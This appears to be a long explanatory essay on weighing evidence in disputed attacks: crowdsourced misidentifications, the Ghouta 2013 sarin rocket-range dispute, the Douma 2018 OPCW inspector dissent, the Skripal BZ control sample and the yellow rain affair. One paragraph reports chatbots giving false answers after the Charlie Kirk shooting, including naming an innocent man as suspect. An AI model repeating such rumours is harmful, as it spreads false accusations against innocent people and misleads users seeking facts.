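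Rahwan and his colleagues found that participants in the Tag Challenge became more selective as the deadline approached, sending more of their messages to people in the target cities. Rahwan said that in Boston everyone wanted to help, including people who were incapable or misinformed, and that "having too many people involved might actually make things worse". The contests were also much easier than a criminal investigation. The organisers knew the right answers, the targets had agreed to take part, and a wrong guess did little harm. The results show that a crowd can locate someone, but they do not show whether it can work out who committed a crime.

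Once the FBI had published its photographs, the public could usefully help by saying whether they recognised either man. Hern compared this to a wanted poster, which shows a face to as many people as possible without requiring them to announce their guesses. A private tip is worth sending even if it has only a 2% chance of being right. Investigators could check 50 names sent in for one of the men, with some wasted work, but users who published those names would be accusing at least 49 innocent men.

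Better organisation can also help. Sedition Hunters, an online community formed to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, used hashtags, spreadsheets and its own websites to keep track of suspects. A few leading accounts gathered, processed and distributed most of the information. The group had much more time than the searchers in Boston, and it had many images from the scene of the crime.

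### Later misidentifications

Users continued to name innocent people after later attacks. After the April 2024 stabbings at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, they wrongly identified a university student as the attacker, and an Australian television network repeated his name.

Some false identifications are fabricated rather than based on a mistaken resemblance. Since late 2023, social media users have blamed "Sahil Omar", supposedly a 44-year-old migrant, for several American mass shootings and linked him to an explosion at a border crossing near Niagara Falls. No such person exists, although many who repeated the name may have believed the accusation.

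Chatbots were another source of error after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, which relies on a single report by the news-rating company NewsGuard, lists false answers from Grok and Perplexity. The chatbots reportedly told users that Kirk was alive, described genuine video as satire and named an innocent man as the suspect. People had turned to chatbots for clarity while the killer was still at large, but a chatbot's answer does not independently confirm a rumour if it draws on the posts that started it.

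## Ghouta, 2013: a disputed rocket range

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. Western governments blamed the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, while Syria and its ally Russia blamed the rebels. Within a month, a human rights organisation and a newspaper had each published a map that seemed to trace the rockets to an army base. The maps were wrong because one of the rockets could not fly that far. Later evidence has nevertheless strengthened the case against Assad's forces.

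### What the inspectors found

A United Nations team was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. According to the United Nations (2013) report on the attack, the inspectors spent two hours in Moadamiya, in western Ghouta, and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, in eastern Ghouta. They took blood from 34 survivors with symptoms of poisoning. One laboratory found signs of sarin exposure in 91% of the samples, and a second found them in 85%.

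The inspectors also found two kinds of rocket. The one in Moadamiya was 140 millimetres in diameter and matched the M14, a Soviet design. Those in the eastern suburbs were about 330 millimetres across, with drum-shaped warheads that could each hold about 56 litres of liquid.

Local people had walked over the sites and moved fragments before the inspectors arrived, and some turned up carrying other suspected munitions. This makes the position of any fragment less reliable as evidence, but it can't explain the sarin in survivors' blood. The evidence was weakest for the smaller rocket. Its warhead was missing, and none of the 13 samples of soil, metal and cloth from Moadamiya contained intact sarin, although some contained chemicals that sarin leaves behind. Nearly all the blood samples from Moadamiya were positive, so people there had certainly been exposed to sarin.

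The inspectors did not name a culprit because their mandate covered only whether someone had used chemical weapons, and to what extent. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, said it was for others to decide whether to pursue the question of responsibility.

The inspectors gave no death toll either, and the published figures differ by a factor of four. British intelligence counted at least 350 dead, while the American government counted 1,429, including at least 426 children, according to the Arms Control Association. On the thirteenth anniversary, Syria's state news agency published two totals within hours of each other. *Syria marks 13th anniversary of Ghouta chemical massacre, renews justice pledge* (Alzuhairi, 2026) gave 1,144, and *Ghouta chemical attack* (Hadawe, 2026) reported that a survivors' association had documented 1,466. The British figure was an early minimum, so it does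 not contradict the others.

### Two lines on a map

An appendix to the UN report gave the compass bearings of two rockets. In Moadamiya, one pierced a screen of plants above a wall and then made a small crater. The line from the crater back through the hole pointed 35 degrees east of north. In Ein Tarma, the shaft of a larger rocket was stuck in soft earth, pointing back along a bearing of 285 degrees, a little north of west.

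Human Rights Watch (2013) extended both lines and found that they crossed at the base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, north of central Damascus, about 9.5 kilometres from one impact and 9.6 from the other. The 140-millimetre rocket can fly up to 9.8 kilometres. Human Rights Watch said it did not know the range of the larger rocket, but reasoned that most rocket systems could cover the distance. It called the result highly suggestive but not conclusive.

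The New York Times' *U.N. Data on Gas Attack Point to Assad’s Top Forces* (2013) reported that the newspaper had made a similar map without consulting Human Rights Watch. Both maps used the same two bearings and the same untested assumption about range, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The crossing alone was also weak evidence that the rockets came from the same place, because any two lines on a flat map cross somewhere unless they are parallel. The location of the crossing was more informative, but it depended on accurate bearings. An error of 5 degrees moves a line by about 840 metres at a distance of 9.6 kilometres. The New York Times acknowledged that one of the lines might instead lead back to the Mezzeh air base.

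### How far the larger rocket could fly

Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the missing range from photographs and videos. *New Study Refines View of Sarin Attack in Syria* (Chivers, 2014), which the New York Times first ran in December 2013, explains their method. The dimensions of the rocket's motor closely matched those of the Grad, a common 122-millimetre artillery rocket that normally flies about 20 kilometres. Lloyd and Postol then calculated how far the same motor could carry a much heavier and blunter warhead, which Postol compared to a soup can.

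A simplified calculation shows why the warhead matters so much. Without air resistance, a rocket that leaves the ground at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees travels a distance of

range = *v*² / *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A given motor supplies a fixed total push, so doubling the rocket's mass roughly halves its speed and cuts its range to a quarter. To cover 9.6 kilometres, the rocket would need a speed of about 307 metres per second, compared with 140 for 2 kilometres. Air resistance raises both figures, particularly for a warhead with a flat front. A more powerful motor would not necessarily help, because Postol thought the rocket might tumble or break apart at higher speeds.

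Lloyd and Postol first estimated the rocket's maximum range at about 3 kilometres, or between 2.5 and 3.5 depending on the type of Grad motor. In January 2014 they lowered the estimate to about 2 kilometres in *Possible Implications of Faulty US Technical Intelligence in the Damascus Nerve Agent Attack*. Some months earlier, an anonymous blog post, *Estimating the UMLACA Range* (2013), had also put it at about 2.5 kilometres. Lloyd and Postol had never handled one of the rockets, and no public image showed the motor inside. But their earlier estimate of the warhead's volume, also based on pictures, had come close to the inspectors' measurement.

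Lloyd and Postol wrote in the Budapest Business Journal's *How intelligent is U.S. Intelligence?* that the UN had independently reached exactly the same conclusion. The blog post, which was later updated, quotes the UN as calling the estimate a "fair guess", a much weaker endorsement. The exact figure does not matter for the maps, because a rocket with a range of either 2 or 3.5 kilometres could not have reached Ein Tarma from a base 9.6 kilometres away.

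Without that second line, the line from Moadamiya gave only a direction. The smaller rocket has a range of 3.8 to 9.8 kilometres, so the launch site could have been anywhere between those distances along the line. Two witnesses had told Human Rights Watch that the rockets came from the direction of the Mezzeh air base and a nearby army division, both much closer to Moadamiya than the 104th Brigade.

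The New York Times reported the shorter range under a headline that said the new study "refines" the view of the attack. Common Dreams (2013) complained that the newspaper had put its first map on the front page but admitted the problem on page 8, in the eighteenth paragraph.

### The American account and the front line

The short range also cast doubt on what American officials had told the public. John Kerry, then secretary of state, said on 30 August that the United States knew where the rockets had been launched and that they came only from government-controlled areas. The White House published a map of those areas the same day. Lloyd and Postol calculated that a rocket fired from the centre of the government's territory on that map would have had to fly 10 to 15 kilometres. They argued that even the eastern edge of that territory was too far away.

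Their conclusion depended on the White House map. McClatchy's *New Analysis of Rocket Used In Syria Chemical Attack Undercuts U.S. Claims* left out that condition and reported that the rocket could not have been fired from government-held land. But the map may have shown the army's positions inaccurately. The inspectors believed that the rockets in the eastern suburbs had come from the north-west, and Chivers found many places in that direction that the army had held firmly throughout 2013, including factories and a bus station.

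Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who studied videos of the war and later founded Bellingcat, made the same point. He said that a range of more than 2.5 kilometres would put the launch sites between the districts of Jobar and Qaboun, where government forces had been active for months. This was a good answer to Lloyd and Postol's first estimate but a weaker one to their second, because a range of 2 kilometres would put the launch sites closer to the impacts, in an area Higgins's statement did not cover. The range calculation therefore ruled out the 104th Brigade's base but left the launch site uncertain.

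### Hersh's case for the rebels

The American journalist Seymour Hersh offered another explanation in *Whose sarin*, published in the London Review of Books. He wrote that President Obama had left out important intelligence and presented assumptions as facts. His main claim was that American agencies knew the Syrian army was not the only party in the war with access to sarin. He wrote that the agencies had produced highly classified reports in the months before the attack, and that these led to a formal military planning document.

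If Hersh was right that rebels had access to sarin, investigators could not blame the government merely because the weapon was sarin. The range estimate seemed to support his case, since it put the launch sites nearer the front line rather than at a mountain base that rebels had never entered. Rebels also had Grad rockets, which could have supplied the motors. But access to sarin would not show that rebels had filled and fired these particular rockets.

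Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013), which came out a week before the organization's map, based its attribution mainly on who owned the rockets. The Soviet Union had supplied Syria with 200 launchers for the 140-millimetre type in the 1960s. Earlier suspected chemical attacks on opposition areas had reportedly involved the 330-millimetre type. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the arms experts it consulted had seen rebels with either rocket or its launcher, though a rebel group could have captured some unnoticed. The evidence was stronger for the 330-millimetre type, because nobody had previously documented the 140-millimetre type on either side of the war.

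The scale of the attack was harder to reconcile with rebel responsibility. Lloyd and Postol counted at least 12 of the larger rockets in Zamalka, each able to carry more than 50 litres. If all were full, the attackers needed more than 600 litres of sarin. They would also have had to hit Moadamiya, 16 kilometres away, with a different weapon a few hours later. Human Rights Watch rejected the suggestion that rebels had caused the deaths by mishandling their own chemicals, because an accident would not explain the two distant sites or the rocket craters.

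There is also evidence that the chemical strikes were coordinated with the army's artillery. In its summary of a criminal complaint, Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) reports that heavy conventional shelling closely followed the chemical strikes on eastern Ghouta and often hit the tops of buildings. Residents had gone to the roofs because sarin vapour is heavier than air and sinks. Government forces were already shelling the area heavily that week, so some of this could be coincidence.

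A reply to Hersh on the legal site Just Security criticised him for not mentioning phone calls that American intelligence had intercepted. In the hours after the attack, an official at the Syrian defence ministry reportedly made panicked calls to the leader of a chemical weapons unit, demanding an explanation. If the account is accurate, it implicates the army but also suggests that some senior officials had not expected the attack. Outsiders have to rely on the American government for what the callers said, and its public account of the launch sites had already proved unreliable.

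### Hexamine

Investigators also looked for chemicals that might show who had made the sarin. Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons defence specialist, focused on hexamine, which Syrian government chemists used as a stabiliser in making sarin. The UN report listed hexamine in 21 of its 30 environmental samples, including all 17 from the eastern suburbs. Kaszeta called this a "smoking gun". Postol disputed the claim at length in an exchange that Gorilla Radio Blog (2018) reprinted.

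Kaszeta's phrase was too strong for the evidence available in 2013. Hexamine is also an ingredient in some explosives, which are common in war zones, and in fuel tablets for camping stoves. Three of the Moadamiya samples contained hexamine but no trace of sarin or its by-products, and only one of the two laboratories listed hexamine. Its presence in every eastern sample is easier to explain if it was part of the sarin mixture, but to identify the maker, investigators also had to know that the government used this recipe and that rebels did not.

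### The undeclared cache

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under pressure from the United States and Russia, and had to declare its entire chemical arsenal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began helping the inspectors search.

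In May 2026, Syrian teams working with OPCW inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs that Assad's government had not declared, along with ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, according to a Reuters report quoted by Al-Bab (2026). On 4 June the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the rockets included the type used in Ghouta (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

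Nakamitsu did not specify which of the two types she meant. Syria's mission to the OPCW compared 25 of the munitions to those used in eastern Ghouta, according to Fenix Insight's summary of the mission's statement. Human Rights Watch found only the 330-millimetre rocket in eastern Ghouta, so the cache probably contained the rocket whose range was disputed.

The discovery is strong evidence that Assad's forces had these rockets. In 2013, outsiders had inferred this mostly from videos. The hexamine is also stronger evidence now that inspectors have found it alongside the ingredients for sarin. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls it a technical signature linking Assad's forces to the attack, which is fair only if nobody else used the same recipe.

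Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others must check the findings. The OPCW has had problems, including a dispute among its inspectors over an attack at Douma in 2018, and the new Syrian government has an interest in blaming the one it overthrew. These are reasons to publish the inspectors' records, but Russia did not offer another explanation for the rockets. Syria must destroy the weapons, so some of the evidence will soon be gone. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the aerial bombs by September.

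### Why the failed proof did not clear the army

Lloyd and Postol were right about the maps, and nothing in the cache changes that. People who took their result as evidence that rebels had fired the rockets made a separate mistake. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the army and the rebels. Evidence about who owned the rockets multiplies the odds that the army was responsible by ten, and the crossing lines, if valid, multiply them by another five, to 50 to 1. If the lines turn out to be worthless, the odds fall to 10 to 1, still in favor of the army being responsible.

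The short range helped the rebel theory slightly, because it ruled out a launch site that only the army could have used. But to favour the rebel theory overall, it would have had to outweigh the evidence about ownership and scale, which did not depend on the rocket's range. The cache has since greatly strengthened the evidence about ownership.

Evidence about the rocket's range still does not show who gave the order or who fired. In *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in our commitment to the complete elimination* (2026), the UK government welcomed the recent arrests of alleged perpetrators of the Ghouta attack. The arrests do not prove guilt, but a trial could produce orders, unit records and testimony about where the launchers stood.

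## Douma, 2018: a dispute inside the inspectorate

Outsiders led the argument over the rockets at Ghouta. After a chemical attack on the nearby town of Douma on 7 April 2018, however, two of the OPCW's own employees challenged its investigation. Their leaked papers became the main evidence for people who believed rebels had staged the attack.

Douma was then the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April, and government air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, 43 people died in a three-storey building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. Around midnight, people found a second cylinder in an empty building nearby, on a bed in a room with a hole in the ceiling. The rebels agreed to surrender the next morning.

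On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response. OPCW inspectors did not reach the first building until 21 April and the second until 25 April, when Russian military police controlled the area. The three governments had a stake in the result before the inspectors had seen either cylinder, because the strikes would have had no justification if the inspectors had found that there was no chemical attack.

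The OPCW's fact-finding team published a short interim report in July 2018 and a final one on 1 March 2019. The team found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, but it had no authority to say who. A separate OPCW team later concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023).

### The standard of proof

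The OPCW makes a finding on "reasonable grounds" when it has a sufficient and reliable body of information to support it. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The attribution team is not a court and could not compel anyone to testify, and Syria did not let it visit the sites. The team gathered 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and weighed all the evidence together, so no single item had to prove the case.

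Both teams cited "reasonable grounds", a phrase that can cover quite different degrees of confidence. In 2019 the fact-finding team thought it "possible" that the cylinders were the source of the chlorine. In 2023 the attribution team linked the gas to both cylinders and the cylinders to a Syrian helicopter.

Neither finding would be enough to convict anyone. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that Syrian prosecutors should bring chemical weapons charges against a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The Douma finding identifies an incident and a military unit, but prosecutors would still need evidence about the person on trial.

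### Henderson's cylinders

Ian Henderson was one of the OPCW's first inspectors. He visited the building with the bedroom cylinder and later examined both cylinders. Whether he belonged to the fact-finding team is disputed, but he had the same data as the three outside experts it hired. In December 2018 those experts reported that falling cylinders could have caused the damage. According to al-bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an account highly critical of those who deny the attack, Henderson received his own simulation results in late January 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion.

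Henderson argued that the cylinder on the roof should not have stopped there. It lay with its valve end in a hole in the concrete, but in his simulations a cylinder dropped from 500 metres went straight through. The bedroom cylinder seemed too long to have come through the hole in the ceiling with its valve intact, and he could not find a way for it to have bounced onto the bed. He concluded that there was a "higher probability" that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. Since rebels held the town, that would mean they had faked an air attack.

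The experts who advised the attribution team objected to the figure of 500 metres, for which Henderson had given no reason. Without air resistance, an object that falls from height *h* lands at a speed of

*v* = √(2*gh*)

with *g* as in the Ghouta range formula. A fall of 500 metres ends at about 99 metres per second and a fall of 175 metres at about 59. The energy of the impact is proportional to the height, so the longer fall delivers nearly three times as much. One expert had calculated that the damage to the roof fitted an impact at about 55 metres per second, which corresponds to a drop of about 175 metres once air resistance is included.

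Henderson's simulations are therefore evidence against a direct fall from 500 metres but not against a fall from a lower height, and his paper made an exception for drops from well below 500 metres. Henderson claimed only that rebels had more likely than not staged the attack, but the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, an activist group that published his leaked paper in May 2019, declared this "beyond reasonable doubt".

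The height from which the cylinder fell is still unknown. The experts could not agree on whether it hit a wall above the roof first. If it did, it would have lost some speed there and so would have fallen from higher up.

The hole in the bedroom was 166 centimetres long, while the cylinder with its metal frame and tail fins originally measured about 167.5. The impact bent the fins, and the OPCW's experts estimated that the damaged assembly was only about 150 centimetres long, which is a good answer to Henderson's point about length.

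The cylinder's position on the bed is harder to explain. The bed was not under the hole, and the cylinder pointed the opposite way from when it hit the roof. The experts suggested that it lost most of its speed in the roof, struck the floor, turned over and bounced. They considered this "conceivable" but saw no mark on the floor, although debris might have hidden a small one. The odd position supports Henderson only if it is more likely to result from someone placing the cylinder by hand than from a fall. Someone faking an air attack would more naturally have left the cylinder under the hole.

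The attribution team also simulated almost 80,000 trajectories to see whether a single helicopter could have dropped one cylinder that landed nose-first and another that landed flat. It could, because tilting the cylinder only four degrees more at release changed a flat landing into a nose-first one. But a model this sensitive can reproduce many different landings, so its match with the two in Douma only weakly supports the team's account.

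Damage to the roof cylinder is better evidence of a fall. The valve had broken off, and marks on the body matched the grid of a metal mesh lying beside it, suggesting that the cylinder had struck the mesh at speed. Larson (2026) disputes this in *Was Douma 2018 a Chemical Weapons Attack or a Concealed Mass Murder?*, which contends that two people scratched the cylinder by carrying it over the mesh, and that an artillery shell had made the hole in the roof earlier. The attribution team's specialists saw no shell fragments on the roof, and Larson concedes that the fragments a shell usually leaves are missing.

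Nobody can now settle the matter by examining the cylinders. Syria had told the OPCW that it was storing them in a secure place, but in July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed them. Photographs also show that between 8 and 21 April, before the inspectors first saw the roof, people turned over the cylinder there and removed most of its metal frame. The OPCW judged that these changes did not affect its findings, but they made the team rely more on early photographs.

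### Traces of chlorine

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so the inspectors had to look for the compounds it leaves behind. One of these is trichlorophenol, a molecule with three chlorine atoms. Brendan Whelan, an OPCW chemist, was the main author of the first draft of the fact-finding report. According to Whelan (2026), the levels of trichlorophenols in the samples were no different from those expected in the natural environment. He complained in March 2019 that the final version left this out, which he considered an important omission.

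Household bleach can also produce trichlorophenol. The fact-finding team used the term "reactive chlorine", which includes bleach. It thought chlorine gas was likely, but its evidence did not rule out someone having splashed bleach around.

The attribution team had stronger evidence. Laboratories had identified tetrachlorophenol, which has a fourth chlorine atom. Adding that atom takes highly concentrated chlorine gas, and no published research shows bleach doing it. Some pesticides contain tetrachlorophenol, but always with much larger amounts of pentachlorophenol, which none of the relevant samples contained.

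Conifer wood from both buildings contained trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride. Chlorine gas produces both compounds. To produce them without the gas, someone would have had to treat the wood with bleach and hydrochloric acid in separate steps, rinsing it thoroughly in between. Scientists did not commonly know at the time that this combination was a sign of chlorine, so a forger would have had little reason to attempt it.

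The pattern across the samples is the best answer to Whelan's point about natural levels. Phenols were most heavily chlorinated close to the roof cylinder and less so in the street, and a control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance had no reportable amount of chlorinated phenols. Natural background levels would not be expected to vary with distance from the cylinder.

One of the key samples, concrete containing tetrachlorophenol from the building where people died, has a weaker chain of custody than the rest. An unnamed third party collected it on 8 April, and it did not reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until 24 July. The OPCW says it reconstructed who held the sample in between. The finding doesn't depend on that sample alone, because the same compound was in a pillow cover and paint that inspectors themselves collected from the bedroom.

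The chemistry is good evidence that chlorine gas escaped in both buildings, but it can't show how the cylinders got there. The attribution team tested the idea that rebels had used bleach to imitate gas. Larson now accepts that the cylinders probably released chlorine and argues that rebels carried them in and opened them. The samples would look much the same if he were right, so evidence against his account has to come from the damage, the witnesses and the records of aircraft.

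### The toxicologists' doubts

The dissenters' best argument concerns the victims' symptoms. On 6 June 2018 Whelan and three colleagues met four German military toxicologists to ask whether exhuming the bodies would be useful. The toxicologists advised against it, then looked at photographs and videos of the dead. According to Whelan's record, quoted in New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked*, they saw "no correlation between symptoms and chlorine exposure".

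Chlorine smells strongly and irritates the lungs, so people usually notice it and get away. Maté (2026) explains in *‘Highly Protected’*, a report sympathetic to Whelan, that the toxicologists were struck by how suddenly the victims seemed to have collapsed, in piles in the middle of two rooms, and by the rapid foaming at their mouths and noses. A nerve agent could have caused this, but the laboratories had found none. The head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time recorded that the toxicologists had raised the possibility of a staged attack.

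Nobody had been assigned to take minutes, and Whelan wrote his record about two months later from memory and notes, so its wording may not be exact. But the laboratory head's account matches Whelan's on the main point, and the OPCW had chosen these experts itself.

The final report of 2019 did not mention the meeting. After consulting other toxicologists, the fact-finding team wrote that it was not possible to link the symptoms precisely to a specific chemical, without saying that some of the earlier experts had ruled chlorine out.

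Whelan's supporters also pointed to blood and other biological samples in which laboratories found no relevant chemicals. This was a much weaker argument because, as al-bab (2019) noted, nobody had expected those tests to detect chlorine. Unlike a nerve agent, chlorine leaves no distinctive trace in the body that doctors can test for later.

In 2023 the attribution team offered an explanation for the sudden deaths. It estimated that chlorine in the building had reached at least 1,000 parts per million; more than 400 can kill within minutes. In two computer models, gas poured down through the hole in the roof and cut off escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second after about 60. Many residents had been sheltering in the basement from bombs. The usual advice in a chemical attack was to climb, because chlorine is heavier than air, but in this building climbing took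 people towards the cylinder. Most of the dead were on the stairs and the first and second floors.

This would explain why the victims failed to escape, if the roof cylinder emptied quickly. Rapid emptying was an assumption in the models, so their results are not independent evidence of it. A video taken about an hour after the attack shows frost on the cylinder, which supports the assumption because a cylinder becomes very cold when liquefied gas rushes out.

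Maté objects that the toxicologist who advised the attribution team considered only selected witness accounts and ignored the foaming. The OPCW says this expert also assessed videos and photographs, and its report attributes the foam to acids that form when chlorine meets moisture in the body. Maté's objection that the OPCW has never explained why the German toxicologists were wrong is stronger. The attribution team's discussion of symptoms does not mention those toxicologists, and it lists constricted pupils, a classic sign of nerve agents, without explaining how chlorine could have caused them.

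### What staging would have required

These gaps support staging only if staging explains the evidence as a whole better than an air attack does. The OPCW estimated that each cylinder, full and in its frame, weighed about 297 kilograms. To stage the attack, rebels would have had to carry one up the stairs of each building, during heavy bombardment, without anyone recording it. Empty cylinders would have been lighter but would not explain the chlorine.

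They would also have needed 43 bodies. Larson suggests that the victims were prisoners whom the rebels had killed with chemicals, possibly somewhere else. Images of the dead showed no wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel, and rigor mortis in the early hours of 8 April indicated that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. This rules out people who had died days before, but not prisoners killed that afternoon. The accounts of survivors, rescuers and medical staff are evidence against Larson's idea, because many of these people would have had to lie consistently for years if it were true.

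The flight records are easier to check against the timing of the attack, which witnesses placed between 19:10 and 19:40. Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04. Five Mi-8 or Mi-17 helicopters left Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, between 19:00 and 19:23. Five were circling over the town between 19:10 and 19:38, and the rebels had no aircraft.

Russia also flew this type of helicopter in Syria. The attribution team wrote that it had no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force had operated the helicopters over Douma. That is weaker than proof that the Syrian air force did. The team relied partly on reports that seven such helicopters were at Dumayr under the command of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit, and on similar chlorine cylinders from attacks at Ltamenah and Saraqib. The same team had also blamed Syria for those attacks, so the comparison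 will not persuade someone who already distrusts its work.

Syria and Russia argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless for a government that was already winning. But the rebels gave in within hours of the attack, and people with knowledge of the negotiations told the attribution team that it played a key part in that decision.

Evidence has since emerged that some of the early testimony denying a chemical attack was coerced. In *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (Abou Rahal, 2024), two doctors and a nurse said that Assad's government had forced them to mislead international investigators. In *Now and Then*, Lucas (2026) interviewed Hassan Diab, who was 11 at the time and, Lucas writes, lied about the attack under Russian pressure. All four spoke after Assad's fall, under a government hostile to him, and might have felt pressure from that government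 too. But in January 2023, while Assad was still in power, the OPCW had already reported threats against medical staff and rescuers.

### Secrecy and the leaks

Such threats are one reason the OPCW kept its witnesses anonymous. It also withheld the names of its outside experts, limited access to the draft of the final report to a very small group and forbade employees to discuss their work in public. It had reason to fear interference, since in April 2018 Russian intelligence agents had tried to break into its wireless network from a car park beside its headquarters.

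The same rules made an ordinary technical disagreement look like a cover-up. Henderson could not read the draft report, and he spent two weeks trying to find someone who would take his paper before leaving it in the OPCW's document archive. The director-general's chief of cabinet, Sébastien Braha, then told staff by email to get it out and to "remove all traces" of its delivery. According to al-bab, Braha was objecting to the use of a secure archive for an unofficial paper, but anyone who read the email without knowing this could easily take it as an order to destroy evidence.

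Within days, the head of the new attribution team asked Henderson for everything he knew. The 2023 report discusses his calculations in detail, but it came almost four years after the final fact-finding report. If the OPCW had published the competing calculations together in March 2019, engineers elsewhere could have seen at once how much the results depended on the assumed height.

In August 2019, Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him raise the toxicologists' doubts with the director-general. Braha, the chief of cabinet, replied that staff should "not engage with this person". Whelan says Braha had been France's representative at the OPCW when France took part in the air strikes. That made him a poor choice to decide whether such a complaint went any further, though it doesn't show that he acted improperly.

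In October 2019 Whelan told a private meeting in Brussels that officials had manipulated the investigation to reach a "pre-ordained" conclusion. Reports of his claims suggested that his draft had described Douma as a "non chemical-related event". The draft, which appeared online some weeks later, listed such an event as one of several possibilities and did not rule out a chemical attack, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them*.

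Maté writes that in June 2018 officials tried to replace that draft with a version that overstated the evidence, and that Whelan stopped them with an email of protest. The OPCW says that the drafters, including Whelan, agreed in writing to the interim report it then published. Both accounts can be true, in which case Whelan's protest succeeded in 2018 and his remaining complaint is about the final report, which the OPCW issued after he had left.

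### A control sample in the Skripal case

Even a genuine laboratory document can mislead someone who has only part of the file. In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in England. Britain blamed Russia, and the OPCW had laboratories test samples. In April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report that recorded traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but seldom kills them. He suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, added that NATO armies had used BZ and that Russia had never made it.

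The laboratory did find BZ, but according to al-bab, the OPCW explained a few days later that it was in a control sample and had no connection with the Skripals. Test organisers put a known substance in a control sample to check that a laboratory can identify it. The laboratory was therefore right to report BZ, but only someone who knew which sample was the control could interpret the result. The public OPCW report had not mentioned BZ, and Sputnik presented this as suspicious.

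Lavrov may have misunderstood the document, or he may not have cared whether he was right. The confidentiality that protected the test also let him quote an accurate result in support of a false conclusion before the OPCW had explained the result.

### The tribunal ruling

The OPCW investigated the leaks and in February 2020 accused both men of deliberately breaching confidentiality, although it did not have enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's paper. It barred Whelan from working there again. He appealed to the International Labour Organisation's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies.

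The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded Whelan 20,000 euros in damages and 2,000 in costs. He had originally sought 350,000. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the judges found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. The ruling attracted almost no attention for about six months, until Maté published Whelan's article about it on 30 April 2026. Supporters then declared that the tribunal had vindicated him.

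The judges vindicated Whelan as an employee but did not decide whether chlorine killed the people in Douma, who dropped the cylinders, or whether the final report was sound. Almassian's programme, which took Whelan's side, and al-bab, which is scathing about him, agree that the judges did not settle the argument about the attack. Whelan describes his success as correcting "a single wrongdoing".

The OPCW's written defence is more relevant to Douma than the judgment. In a passage Maté quotes, the OPCW objected that Whelan's letters contained protected information from toxicology experts, and said this information "was not included in the Final Report". That confirms the omission Whelan had complained about since 2019. It doesn't show that the toxicologists were right, or that officials left their opinion out to protect the governments that had bombed Syria. The OPCW could have answered both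 suspicions by publishing the toxicologists' reasons, without their names, alongside those of the experts who disagreed.

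## State accusations of hidden biological weapons programmes

There is no equivalent for biological weapons of the treaty organisation that backed the inspectors at Douma, which had its own laboratories and the right to ask for access. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. It also allows research, and it bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A freezer of anthrax samples may therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner intends. As a result, it is easy to accuse a state of running a secret programme and hard to settle the accusation. States have made false accusations both by mistake and on purpose.

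### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with mycotoxins (fungal poisons). *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the full charge, according to which Laotian and Vietnamese forces had used the toxins against Hmong villages in Laos and against the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) treats the episode as a lesson in mistakes to avoid when policing a treaty.

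Refugees had been telling such stories since 1976. Many described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft, left spots on leaves and roofs, and made people ill. Haig's only physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. Mirocha and a university chemist later reported the toxins in a few more samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks.

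Other laboratories could not repeat these results. The US Army's own chemists tested many more samples and found no trichothecenes, and government laboratories in Britain, France and Sweden found none either. At such low concentrations, a little contamination or a misread signal can produce a false positive. The body also clears these toxins quickly, so traces found in blood weeks after a supposed attack are more likely to come from mouldy food.

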